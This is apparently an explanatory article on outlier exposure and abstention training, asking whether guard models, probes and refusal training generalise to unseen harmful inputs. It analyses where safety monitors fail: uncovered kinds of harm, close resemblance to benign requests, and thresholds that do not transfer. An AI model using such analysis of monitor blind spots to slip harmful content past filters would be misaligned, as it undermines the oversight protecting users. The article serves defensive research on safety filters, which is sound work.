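# Does training language models to abstain on known outliers generalise to unseen harmful inputs?

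## What does it mean to train a language model to abstain on outliers?

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to abstain on inputs that belong to none of its categories. Developers add examples of such inputs to the training data and train the model to treat them differently from the rest, hoping that it will also abstain on kinds of outlier they didn't collect. Researchers developed the method on image recognition and ordinary text classification, where an outlier is usually a picture or sentence from another dataset. In AI safety, developers train a chatbot, or a filter that screens its inputs, on requests known to be harmful, and similarly hope that it will reject kinds of harmful request that were not in the training data.

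Few studies apply the original method unchanged to language models and harmful inputs. Most of the evidence comes from similar methods, such as training safety filters and fine-tuning models to refuse. Results from methods closer to the original are stronger evidence.

### Two ways to train on outliers

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of K labels. For each input it computes K raw scores (logits), and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A classifier for sport, politics and computing must therefore divide all of its probability among those three labels, even when the input is a cake recipe. A low top probability can help identify inputs that fit none of the labels, but deep networks also tend to label strange inputs with high confidence, which is why researchers include such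 inputs in training.

An in-distribution input is the kind the model learned to handle normally. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source, or is of a kind, that the training data lacks, and it may be harmless. Training outliers are extra examples on which developers train the model to abstain, or hold back.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, left the list of labels alone and added a second term to the training loss:

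$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big]$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label k. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability. The second compares the model's prediction on a training outlier $x'$ with the uniform distribution, and is smallest when every label gets a probability of exactly 1/K. The weight λ needs tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for values that hardly affected accuracy on the normal task, and settled on 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. At test time, the highest label probability is used as the score, and a lower score means that the input looks more like an outlier.

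The alternative is to give outliers a label of their own. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, added an abstention class, numbered K+1, assigned it to every training outlier, and trained with plain cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(x')\big]$$

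The model abstains whenever $p_{K+1}(x) \ge \delta$, where the threshold δ depends on how much risk is acceptable in the application. The loss has no extra weight to tune.

Suppose the three-topic classifier has a fourth output for abstention, and the cake recipe is a training outlier. Its logits for the recipe are 2.0 for sport, 1.0 for politics, 0.5 for computing and 3.0 for abstain. The exponentials are roughly 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 20.09 and sum to about 31.84, so abstention gets a probability of 20.09/31.84 ≈ 0.63 and the loss is −log 0.63 ≈ 0.46. With δ at 0.5, the model abstains. With δ at 0.7, it answers "sport", though it gives that label a probability of only 0.23. If a sports article produced the same logits, the loss would be −log 0.23 ≈ 1.46, and training would lower the abstention logit instead of raising it.

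The uniform-target version has no fourth output, so the three topic logits alone give probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 (their resemblance to the earlier figures is a coincidence). The loss is the average of −log 0.63, −log 0.23 and −log 0.14, or about 1.30. Its minimum is log 3 ≈ 1.10, when each topic has a third of the probability, so training lowers the logit for sport and raises the other two until all three are equal.

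What a model would learn if it minimised these losses perfectly is the subject of Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For the abstention class the answer is

$$p(K{+}1\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid o)\,p(o)}{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)+p(x\mid o)\,p(o)}$$

where i stands for in-distribution data, o for training outliers, and p(o) for the outliers' share of the mix. The K topics have dropped out. This is the same quantity that a plain two-way classifier, normal against outlier, would learn. Changing the share of outliers shifts the probabilities but leaves the ranking of inputs as it was, so a new threshold can absorb the change.

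The uniform-target score comes out differently, as

$$p(i\mid x)\Big[\max_k p(k\mid x,i)-\frac{1}{K}\Big]+\frac{1}{K}$$

and so mixes two things: whether the input is normal, and whether its topic is clear. Take a text that is certainly normal but torn between three topics, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its score is 0.40. A text that is as likely as not to be an outlier, but would plainly be about sport if it were normal, scores 0.67. The normal text looks like the worse outlier. With an abstention class the two would get abstention probabilities of 0 and 0.5, the right way round.

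Both formulas refer to the training outliers and to no others. Where neither the normal data nor the training outliers put any probability, the fraction above is zero over zero, and the loss places no constraint on the model. An unseen kind of harm may well lie in such a region, and what the model does there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Much therefore hangs on coverage, meaning how far the training outliers represent the inputs that will need abstention in use. (Work on selective question answering uses the same word for the share of questions that a model answers.)

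An extra class for abstention may also miss unfamiliar inputs, because its logit is high only when the network's internal representation of an input points in the direction of that class's weight vector, and representations of unseen inputs could point in any direction. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge this objection and respond with experiments. The papers disagree about which loss works better. Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less competitive, Thulasidasan and colleagues found it often superior, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the methods perform about equally when trained in the same way. That controlled comparison is probably the best guide, and it suggests that the choice of loss matters less than the choice of outliers.

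### What the idea becomes in a language model

Hendrycks and colleagues tried outlier exposure on small language models. They trained the models to push their prediction for each token (a word, part of a word or a character) of an outlier text towards the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so that the models gave such text a low probability. This produces a detector of unusual text but doesn't train the model to decline to answer. The forms of abstention training used for safety look different.

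A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a whole conversation safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard made by adding a classification layer to a pretrained language model and fine-tuning it on labelled conversations. Other guards write their label as text. The one in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) first writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", then names a category of harm. The model also assigns a probability to a written label. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard whose first word is "Yes" or "No", and computes a score for each word by summing the likelihoods of all its spelling variants among the most probable tokens.

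A guard is an abstention classifier with its K normal classes merged into one. This comparison is justified because Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that, at the optimum, the K normal labels contribute nothing to the abstention probability. The loss is nearly identical, but the training outliers differ. The original recipe uses a broad, uncurated sample of other material. A guard's outliers are the harms its developers thought of, and its "safe" class has to hold everything else, so the outliers may cover a much narrower range.

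A probe does the same job from inside the monitored model. As the model reads a prompt of n tokens, it produces a vector of activations $x_j$ for each token, and a small classifier takes these as its input. In the simplest design that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, consider, the probe flags a prompt when

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\Big) > \tau$$

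where σ squashes the sum into a probability and training fits w and b with two-way cross-entropy. The attraction is cost: the activations exist anyway, so only the probe itself adds computation. In terms of the two losses above, a probe is a guard model that must make do with another model's features.

A chatbot's own refusals are most like an abstention class when refusal has its own token. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, began every training response with one of two new tokens, which marked it as a refusal or an ordinary reply. At test time the model predicts this token first, and the system emits the refusal token if its probability exceeds a threshold. In their illustration, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model emits the refusal token and corrects the premise (H. G. Wells wrote it, in 1897), while with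 a high threshold it emits the reply token and gives the date as 1952. Separate tokens for five categories of refusal let a developer adjust each category separately.

*I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) adds a token that stands for lack of knowledge and trains the model to use it on ordinary text rather than outliers. Whenever the model's most probable next token is wrong, the loss moves a fraction of the target probability from the correct token to the new one, equal to ½(1 − p(correct token)/p(most probable token)). If the correct token has a probability of 0.2 and the most probable one 0.6, a third of the target moves. The model learns to use the new token where its own predictions tend to be wrong. This doesn't show whether a text is harmful, since a model may be able to complete a dangerous set of instructions accurately.

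Ordinary safety fine-tuning uses refusals written in prose instead of an abstention marker. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the cross-entropy loss applies to every token of the refusal. Because a refusal can be worded in any number of ways, no single output gives the model's total probability of abstaining.

### What changes when the output is open-ended

Someone then has to decide which responses count as abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists five kinds of wording, ranging from a flat statement that the model cannot assist, through a rebuttal of the question, to a cautious answer with a disclaimer. It also allows for partial abstention, where a model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. A refusal marker does not guarantee that the text after it is a refusal, so Jain and colleagues had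 a second language model judge the responses. They checked its judgments against their own labels on 150 responses and found about 91% agreement. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the judge counted a qualified answer as a reply, while the scoring rules counted it as a refusal. Any refusal rate for a chatbot has this kind of uncertainty, unlike a classifier's abstention rate.

Timing also complicates abstention. A topic classifier decides once per input, but a chatbot's answer can open with a disclaimer and turn harmful three paragraphs later. Some output filters therefore score every token as it appears, and a rule turns these scores into a decision. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) smooth the scores so that an isolated spike does not stop a harmless answer. One smoothing method, which Kramár and colleagues also test, is a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest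 token. A single token that scores 1 among zeros raises the average to 0.5, and two in a row raise it to 0.75, so a threshold of 0.7 flags only the second case.

According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), smoothing rules that wait for a long run of suspicious tokens miss short harmful answers, and overall test scores don't reveal this because most test sets contain few such answers. The paper's guard flags a response after a single token with very high confidence or two consecutive tokens above a lower threshold, and it never withdraws the flag.

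### Harmful, unanswerable, unfamiliar

A language model can have good reasons to abstain that are unrelated to harm. Wen and colleagues group reasons to abstain by where they arise. The query may be unanswerable, either because it is incomplete ("What causes the symptoms?") or because nobody could know the answer (the fastest form of transport in 2050). The model may lack the knowledge, such as the occupation of an obscure person. The query or response may also conflict with human values, as when a user asks for help in hurting someone. In their formal version, each reason has a score between 0 and 1. The system abstains outright if any score is 0, answers if all are 1, and otherwise combines the scores by a rule its designer chooses.

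Outlier detection adds another reason to abstain, which is that the input is unlike the training data. This is related to lack of knowledge but distinct from it, because a model can be unsure about a familiar type of question and confident about an unfamiliar type of input, as in the cake recipe example. For harmful inputs, we should therefore distinguish at least three properties, namely whether an input is harmful, unanswerable or unfamiliar, since none of these implies another.

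Harmful inputs often resemble familiar ones. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because malicious prompts closely resemble common, valuable requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble everyday programming questions. A detector that looks for unusual inputs would have little basis for flagging such prompts.

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and tested a guard model trained on other data. The guard flagged none of them. The researchers then added an OOD detector, which uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the safe training conversations. The combination flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6%. Because all the Swahili conversations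 were harmless, the guard's original score of zero flags doesn't show whether it can recognise harmless Swahili or would let anything in Swahili through.

A system can distinguish some of these grounds by giving each its own threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a small guard for Bangla that refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, sends it for review if the most probable label has a probability of at most 0.55, and otherwise lets it pass. A prompt with 0.30 on "unsafe" and 0.50 on its most probable label would go to review. This separates harm from doubt but does not detect unfamiliarity, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about something new.

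### Counting the errors

Suppose a guard scores 100 safe in-distribution conversations and 20 unsafe ones of a new kind, where a higher score means more suspicious. Nine of the unsafe conversations each score higher than 99 of the safe ones, ten score higher than 90, and the last scores higher than 60.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 20 unsafe conversations with each of the 100 normal ones gives 2,000 pairs. The unsafe conversation scores higher in 9 × 99 + 10 × 90 + 60 = 1,851 of them, so the AUROC is about 0.93.

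FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of outliers. Here, catching 19 of the 20 outliers also flags ten of the 100 safe conversations, so FPR95 is 10%.

Recall at 1% false positives is the share of unsafe conversations flagged when the threshold may flag at most 1% of the safe in-distribution conversations. Here that limit allows one safe conversation to be flagged, and the threshold catches 9 of the 20 unsafe ones, or 45%. Feng and colleagues use this as their main measure.

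The same guard, on the same conversations, thus has an AUROC of 0.93 and a recall of 45% at a 1% false positive rate. The recall is more informative for a deployed filter, because most traffic is harmless and a filter that flags a tenth of it is hardly usable. Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand is unsafe, then among a million conversations this guard would catch 450 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones.

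The 1% limit holds only for safe conversations like those used to set the threshold. The guard with the added detector met that limit on in-distribution conversations but flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that detect harmful requests. A threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

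## Does abstention training carry over to new outliers in ordinary text and image classification?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tested outlier exposure and the abstention class on small text and image classifiers, using test outliers from datasets not used in training. These experiments are the main reason for hoping that abstention training will work in language models. The methods worked very well when the new outliers differed from the normal data in topic or genre, but often poorly when they closely resembled it.

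### From Wikipedia to emails and restaurant reviews

Hendrycks and colleagues began with three text classifiers, all small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. One sorted messages from online discussion groups into 20 topics (the 20 Newsgroups dataset), one sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), and one labelled film review extracts as positive or negative (SST). After normal training, the researchers fine-tuned each classifier with Wikipedia sentences as training outliers. They then tested it on ten other sources, including image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and weblogs, without tuning anything to these sources.

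A threshold that caught 90% of the outliers also flagged 42.4% of the normal newsgroup messages before the fine-tuning and 4.9% after it. The share fell from 43.5% to 0.8% for questions and from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews. With Wikipedia sentences as the only training outliers, the fine-tuning lowered the classifiers' confidence on many kinds of text that are not much like Wikipedia.

The results for language models were more mixed. The normal data was Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, the training outliers again came from Wikipedia, and the test outliers were five kinds of web text. For models that read whole words, average false positives at 90% recall fell from 48.5% to 0.98%. For models that read single characters, they fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%. (The paper prints 89.4% as the average, but the five results it lists average 82.9%.) On weblogs, the character-level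 models had to flag practically all the normal text to catch 90% of the outliers, both before and after the outlier training. Their average AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so the training improved the scores but didn't produce a usable detector. The paper doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of model. One possible reason is that the word-level models scored passages of 70 words, while the character-level models scored passages of 150 characters, which is perhaps 25 to 30 words and gives the detector less evidence.

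### Which training outliers helped

Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the training outliers, mostly with images. When they made artificial outliers by adding noise to normal images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at spotting other outliers. Real images worked, and their variety mattered more than their quantity. The researchers trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, using outliers from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that allows for outliers being rare. It was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. In other experiments, 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as a larger sample. The exact source of the outliers sometimes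 made little difference too. For film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.90.

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. Training a classifier for photographed house numbers with ordinary photographs as outliers cut its FPR95 on icons and emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%. It was more important that the training outliers resemble the normal data. In the text experiments, preprocessing the Wikipedia sentences to make them more like the normal texts improved detection significantly. Without this step, a network may learn to separate the two training sets by a feature that is irrelevant to the intended distinction, such as formatting.

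*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) reported an asymmetry of this kind in a network that classified handwritten digits. Training with handwritten letters as outliers also taught the network to reject photographs, but training with photographs as outliers did not teach it to reject letters. A network can tell a colour photograph from a white digit on a black background without using the digit's shape, so what it learns from photographs may not help it reject letters. The house-number classifier did learn to reject photographed letters when trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, probably because house numbers are themselves photographs, so it could not rely on such easy cues.

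However, close outliers are not always the best ones to train on. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on plain noise, so detectors apparently need some easy outliers too.

### An abstention class on the same texts

Thulasidasan and colleagues repeated the text experiments with an abstention class. They used the same three normal datasets and type of network, and assigned Wikipedia sentences to the abstention class. They then tested on five unseen sources: IMDB film reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, image captions (Multi30K), sentences from a translation test (WMT16), and short sentences written for research on logical inference (SNLI).

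On 20 Newsgroups against IMDB, the paper reports an FPR95 of 1.78% for the abstention class and 18.6% for outlier exposure. On SST against image captions, the abstention class does worse, at 70.9% against 33.0%. However, the outlier exposure figures match those Hendrycks and colleagues published for 90% recall, whereas the abstention class had to catch 95% of the outliers. The comparisons therefore understate the abstention class's advantage on IMDB and somewhat overstate its disadvantage on captions. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it gives a fairer comparison. In each cell below, the first number is for outlier exposure and the second is for the abstention class.

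| Test outliers | 20 Newsgroups | TREC | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.935 / 0.992 | 0.994 / 1.000 | 0.859 / 0.994 |
| Yelp | 0.978 / 0.996 | 0.997 / 0.990 | 0.927 / 0.997 |
| SNLI | 0.951 / 0.983 | 0.981 / 0.970 | 0.868 / 0.922 |
| WMT16 | 0.988 / 0.993 | 0.998 / 0.999 | 0.929 / 0.906 |
| Captions | 0.973 / 0.995 | 0.997 / 0.976 | 0.883 / 0.707 |

The abstention class does better in every comparison on 20 Newsgroups, whose messages are fairly long. It does slightly worse on Yelp. Its other losses all occur where both the normal texts and the test outliers are short, and the only large one is with SST as the normal text and captions as the outliers.

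Another oddity in the SST column is that the abstention class singles out IMDB reviews almost perfectly, even though a film-review classifier could sensibly label them. The same model often treats captions as normal, although a caption describing a dog on a beach has nothing to do with films. This suggests that the model relied on surface features such as length. Wikipedia sentences tend to be longer than the SST extracts, full IMDB reviews are longer still, and captions are short. Neither paper tests this explanation, and it can't fully explain the results, since the newsgroup classifier recognised IMDB reviews as outliers although newsgroup posts and IMDB reviews are both long.

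Outlier exposure coped better with the captions because its score depends partly on how clearly an input fits one of the normal labels. A caption expresses no clear opinion, so its score can be low even if it doesn't resemble Wikipedia. The abstention probability leaves this information out. Similarly, when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained image classifiers using only house numbers as outliers, which represented the test outliers badly, combining the abstention probability with the classifier's confidence in its normal labels helped. For unknown situations, they recommend a score that combines the two, which is the highest probability among the normal labels of a model that also has an abstention class. A guard model whose only labels are "safe" and "unsafe" lacks this second source of information.

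### Can one class hold every kind of outlier?

The theoretical objection to the abstention class is that its logit is high only for outliers whose features point the same way as a fixed weight vector w. The logit is the dot product of w with the input's features h, plus a constant in some networks. Dhamija and colleagues similarly object that an extra class requires all outliers to share one region of feature space, even those that closely resemble a normal class.

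They instead trained the model to give outliers equal probabilities on all the normal labels, as outlier exposure does. In a second version, they also shrank the features of outliers towards zero. If the feature vector h is zero and the logits have no added constants, every logit is zero, so the probabilities are equal whatever the outlier looks like.

They compared these methods on handwritten digits, with letters as training outliers and characters from the Devanagari script as test outliers. They set each threshold so that the network accepted only one Devanagari character in a thousand as a digit, then measured the share of real digits it still classified correctly. This share was 44% for the network with an extra class, 87% for the one trained for equal probabilities, and 91% for the one that also shrank the features. At a looser threshold that accepted one Devanagari character in ten,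 it was 93% for the network with an extra class and 98% for the other two.

This result is weaker support for the objection than it looks, because the network reduced every image to two numbers so that the researchers could plot them. Ten digits already take up most of the directions in a plane, which leaves little room for an eleventh. The researchers also tried a network with 1,024 features, using CIFAR-10 as normal data and half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as training outliers. When the test outliers came from the other half and one in a hundred was accepted, the network with an extra class classified 34.3% of normal images correctly, compared with 35.0% for the network trained for equal probabilities. When the outliers were house numbers, the figures were 48.0% with the extra class and 42.8% with equal probabilities. The objection seems to matter much less when the network has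 more features.

Thulasidasan and colleagues answer the objection mainly with image results. They used 100,000 unlabelled photographs to train CIFAR-10 classifiers to abstain. Photographs of places were a kind of outlier that the classifiers had not seen as a labelled class. FPR95 on these was 0.22%, compared with 17.3% for outlier exposure. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the figures were 23.4% and 49.8%. House numbers remained difficult for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, with an FPR95 of about 40% and a standard deviation of 12 points over five runs.

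The reply is partly convincing, because training adjusts the features as well as w, so a network can learn to map very different outliers to the same direction. But nothing guarantees that it will do so for outliers unlike those in training, and the captions that passed as film reviews may be a case where it didn't. The advantage over outlier exposure is less secure, because it disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both methods identically.

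### How few outliers are enough

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler task in which one class of image, such as aeroplanes, is normal and every other class is an outlier. On 30 classes from the image collection ImageNet, the best earlier method that used no training outliers had an average AUROC of 0.916. A plain two-way classifier trained to separate the normal class from a large set of random photographs reached 0.977, and about 256 random photographs were enough to beat the earlier method. The training outliers included none of the classes used as outliers in the test.

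A single training outlier could be enough for a model to learn something, but the result depended on which image was used. The researchers searched for the most and least useful outlier for each of ten classes. For the plain classifier, the best choices gave an average AUROC of 0.755 and the worst gave 0.263, which is far worse than guessing. They also tried a one-class method, which trains a network to place normal images near a central point and outliers away from it, then scores each image by its distance from that point. This method was less sensitive to the choice of outlier, averaging 0.793 with the best and 0.392 with the worst. On ImageNet, it did better than the plain classifier when there were fewer than about 32 outliers, and the plain classifier caught up after that. With so few outliers, those that resembled the normal images in colour were more often among the worst choices,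 which qualifies the earlier evidence in favour of close outliers.

So few examples were enough partly because the normal class was narrow. A classifier trained only to tell cars from beavers was already a competitive detector of things that are not cars. When the researchers reversed the task, with 29 normal classes and one outlier class, they needed more training outliers, and even with the full set the plain classifier reached only 0.882. A guard model's task is more like the reversed one, because its "safe" class has to include every harmless request.

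Random photographs were also much less useful when the outliers were subtle. The researchers tested this on photographs of manufactured items, where the normal images show intact screws, bottles or cables and the outliers show defective ones. With the full set of random photographs, the plain classifier had an AUROC of 0.66 and the one-class method 0.70, compared with about 0.99 for a specialised method. Using more random photographs hardly changed the scores. A picture of a cat differs from a picture of a screw in colour, background and overall shape, so a network can separate the two perfectly without using the thread of the screw. A damaged screw matches an intact one in nearly all the features that training rewarded. On screws alone, the plain classifier scored 0.62 and the one-class method 0.42.

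Pretraining helped with some fine distinctions. On a task of telling one bird species from others, the plain classifier improved from 0.841 to 0.975 when Liznerski and colleagues built it on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million images with captions. The training outliers added little, since CLIP scored 0.971 without them. On manufacturing defects, the same change raised the score only from 0.66 to 0.76. Modern language models are also pretrained on enormous datasets, so the early text experiments, which used small recurrent networks, may understate what these models can do. But the result on defects suggests that pretraining will not help equally with every subtle difference.

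### Outliers that resemble the normal data

Averages tend to hide similar failures in the standard image tests. Outlier exposure cut the FPR95 of Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier from 58.0% to 12.1% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 64.9% to 62.1% on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are of a similar kind but show other classes. A classifier for 365 types of place did not improve on 69 types missing from its training data (87.3% before, 87.5% after).

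Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training on outliers could even do harm in such cases. They measured errors the other way round, as the share of outliers that a classifier accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of normal images. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and a broad collection of photographs as training outliers, the abstention class cut the share of classroom scenes accepted from 78.3% to zero, but raised the share of CIFAR-10 images accepted from 80.6% to 93.9%. Outlier exposure also raised the CIFAR-10 share, to 84.6%.

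None of these experiments involved harmful requests, and their definition of an outlier would be strange in a safety setting. An input counted as an outlier because of the dataset or class it came from, so the film-review classifier was counted as correct when it rejected film reviews from IMDB. Harmful requests aren't separated from harmless ones in this way. A question about which cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed may come from a careful parent or from someone who wants to make the gas, and the two may use almost the same words. The results on defective screws are probably a better guide to that problem than those on emails and restaurant reviews, where the method did very well.

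## What must be true of the training outliers for transfer to follow?

Suppose that a share c of the harmful inputs a guard meets in use resembles its training outliers, and that the rest does not. Its overall recall is then

$$\text{recall} = c\,r_{\text{cov}} + (1-c)\,r_{\text{unc}}$$

where $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of covered harm that the guard catches and $r_{\text{unc}}$ is the share of uncovered harm that it catches. Take a guard that catches 0.9 of the first and 0.3 of the second. If c is 0.9, recall is 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84. If c is 0.5, recall is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

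The two cases use the same guard and differ only in traffic. When c is 0.5, seven in eight of the harmful inputs the guard misses are of uncovered kinds. Perfect recall on covered harm would raise total recall only from 0.60 to 0.65, while doubling recall on uncovered harm would raise it to 0.75.

Transfer concerns $r_{\text{unc}}$, which means little without the false positive rate. A guard that catches 30% of uncovered harm while flagging 1% of safe inputs has learned something that carries over, unlike one that flags 30% of all inputs. The share c can change, because people who want a harmful answer will tend to keep whichever phrasing gets through. "Resembles" also needs a precise definition, and different theorems define it differently.

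### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the case with no training outliers. A learner sees n examples of normal data, then must classify normal inputs correctly and recognise outliers from a distribution it has never sampled. Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as n grows, whatever the true normal and outlier distributions are. No algorithm achieves this if every pair of distributions is possible.

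One reason is that some inputs can come from either distribution, such as the question about toxic cleaning products that a parent or a poisoner might ask. The better decision on such an input depends on how common outliers are, and normal data contains no information about that.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection by ordinary neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but the guarantee is little help in practice because it in effect requires seeing practically all the normal prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) extended the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again proved impossibility in several settings.

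Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allowed any detector and let the number of examples needed vary from case to case. They found that detection without overlap was still impossible in general. Any finite sample of normal data is consistent with infinitely many ways of classifying the inputs it lacks, so a gap between two normal examples may contain either outliers or other normal inputs.

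They show that detection is learnable under some assumptions. If every outlier lies more than some distance τ from all normal data, a detector can accept inputs within τ of a normal example and reject the rest, and its errors shrink as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if the two distributions don't overlap and either the normal or the outlier density is smooth, meaning it can't change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

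Harmful requests probably violate the distance assumption in many cases, because requests for malicious code can resemble ordinary security work. The distance between the two depends on the representation used to measure it. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about images. They find that detection is feasible when outliers differ clearly in content and style, that it may be impossible when they are similar, and that no single algorithm works in every case.

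Training outliers weaken the assumptions a learner needs. Garov and Chaudhuri describe their setting as roughly ordinary two-class learning with all the examples of one class removed. Outlier exposure puts some of those examples back. If they represent the real outliers well, the problem becomes ordinary supervised classification; otherwise, the learner still has to rely on assumptions.

The training outliers need to be concentrated where the harmful inputs will be, and spreading them over every possible input is not enough. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training outliers that have some probability everywhere, so that the abstention probability is defined for any input. Uniform noise meets that requirement, but they prove that an ideal classifier trained against it ranks inputs only by how common they are in the normal data. The equivalent for text would be random strings of words.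 A guard trained to abstain on those could learn to recognise fluent writing and let through a fluent request for malware.

### What variety guarantees

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, derived a bound on the error of a detector trained with outliers. Let h be the trained detector, f the true answer (normal or outlier) and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of detectors that the network could represent. With probability at least 1 − δ over the M training examples,

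$$\text{error}(h)\le \hat\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h,f)+\epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}})+\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon_{\text{test}}(h',h^*_{\text{ood}})+\mathcal R(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}+\beta$$

Each ε measures how often two detectors disagree, or how often a detector disagrees with the truth. The terms are, in order:

- The training error, which is the detector's error on the normal examples and training outliers it has seen.
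- The reducible error, which measures how far h is from $h^*_{\text{aux}}$, an ideal detector for the training mix. It counts disagreements most heavily on inputs whose frequency differs between training and use. Good training brings it close to zero.
- The distribution shift error. $\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of all detectors that are ideal on the training mix, and $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ is a detector that is ideal on the inputs met in use. The term takes the worst member of the set and measures how often it disagrees with $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ in use.
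- The complexity $\mathcal R(\mathcal H)$, which grows with the range of patterns the network can fit, and the square-root term, which shrinks with more examples.
- β, which is four times the lowest error that any detector in $\mathcal H$ could achieve in use.

More diverse outliers reduce the distribution shift error. Yao and colleagues call one set of outliers more diverse than another if it covers all the same semantic groups and at least one more. Any detector that is ideal on the larger set is also ideal on the smaller. Adding a group can therefore only remove detectors from $\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}$, so the worst remaining detector is no worse than before. It follows that the upper bound on error is no higher with the more diverse set, which is their second theorem.

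For example, suppose that half the inputs in use are harmful and divide equally into fraud, malware, weapons and harassment, so that each kind makes up an eighth of all inputs. A detector trained on fraud and malware could be perfect on both and still let through every request about weapons or harassment, so the distribution shift error is a quarter. Adding weapons to the training outliers rules out that detector and cuts the error to an eighth.

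The theorem therefore gives a reason to collect more kinds of harm, but little support for transfer to kinds that are still missing. In the example, harassment contributes its full eighth until someone adds it to the training outliers. In the recall formula, the theorem concerns an increase in c and gives no lower bound on $r_{\text{unc}}$. A real guard may do much better than the worst detector, because pretraining and the training procedure favour some solutions over others, but the bound does not account for this.

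The proof also assumes that the training outliers are a subset of the real ones, which fails if harmless requests are mislabelled as harmful. It assumes that the network is flexible enough for one detector to be ideal on every kind of outlier at once, and that training brings the first two terms close to zero. The theorem compares only nested sets, so it doesn't rank a set of fraud and malware against a set of weapons and harassment. Lowering the upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, since the guard may already have been catching the added kind of outlier.

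### Guarding against nearby outliers

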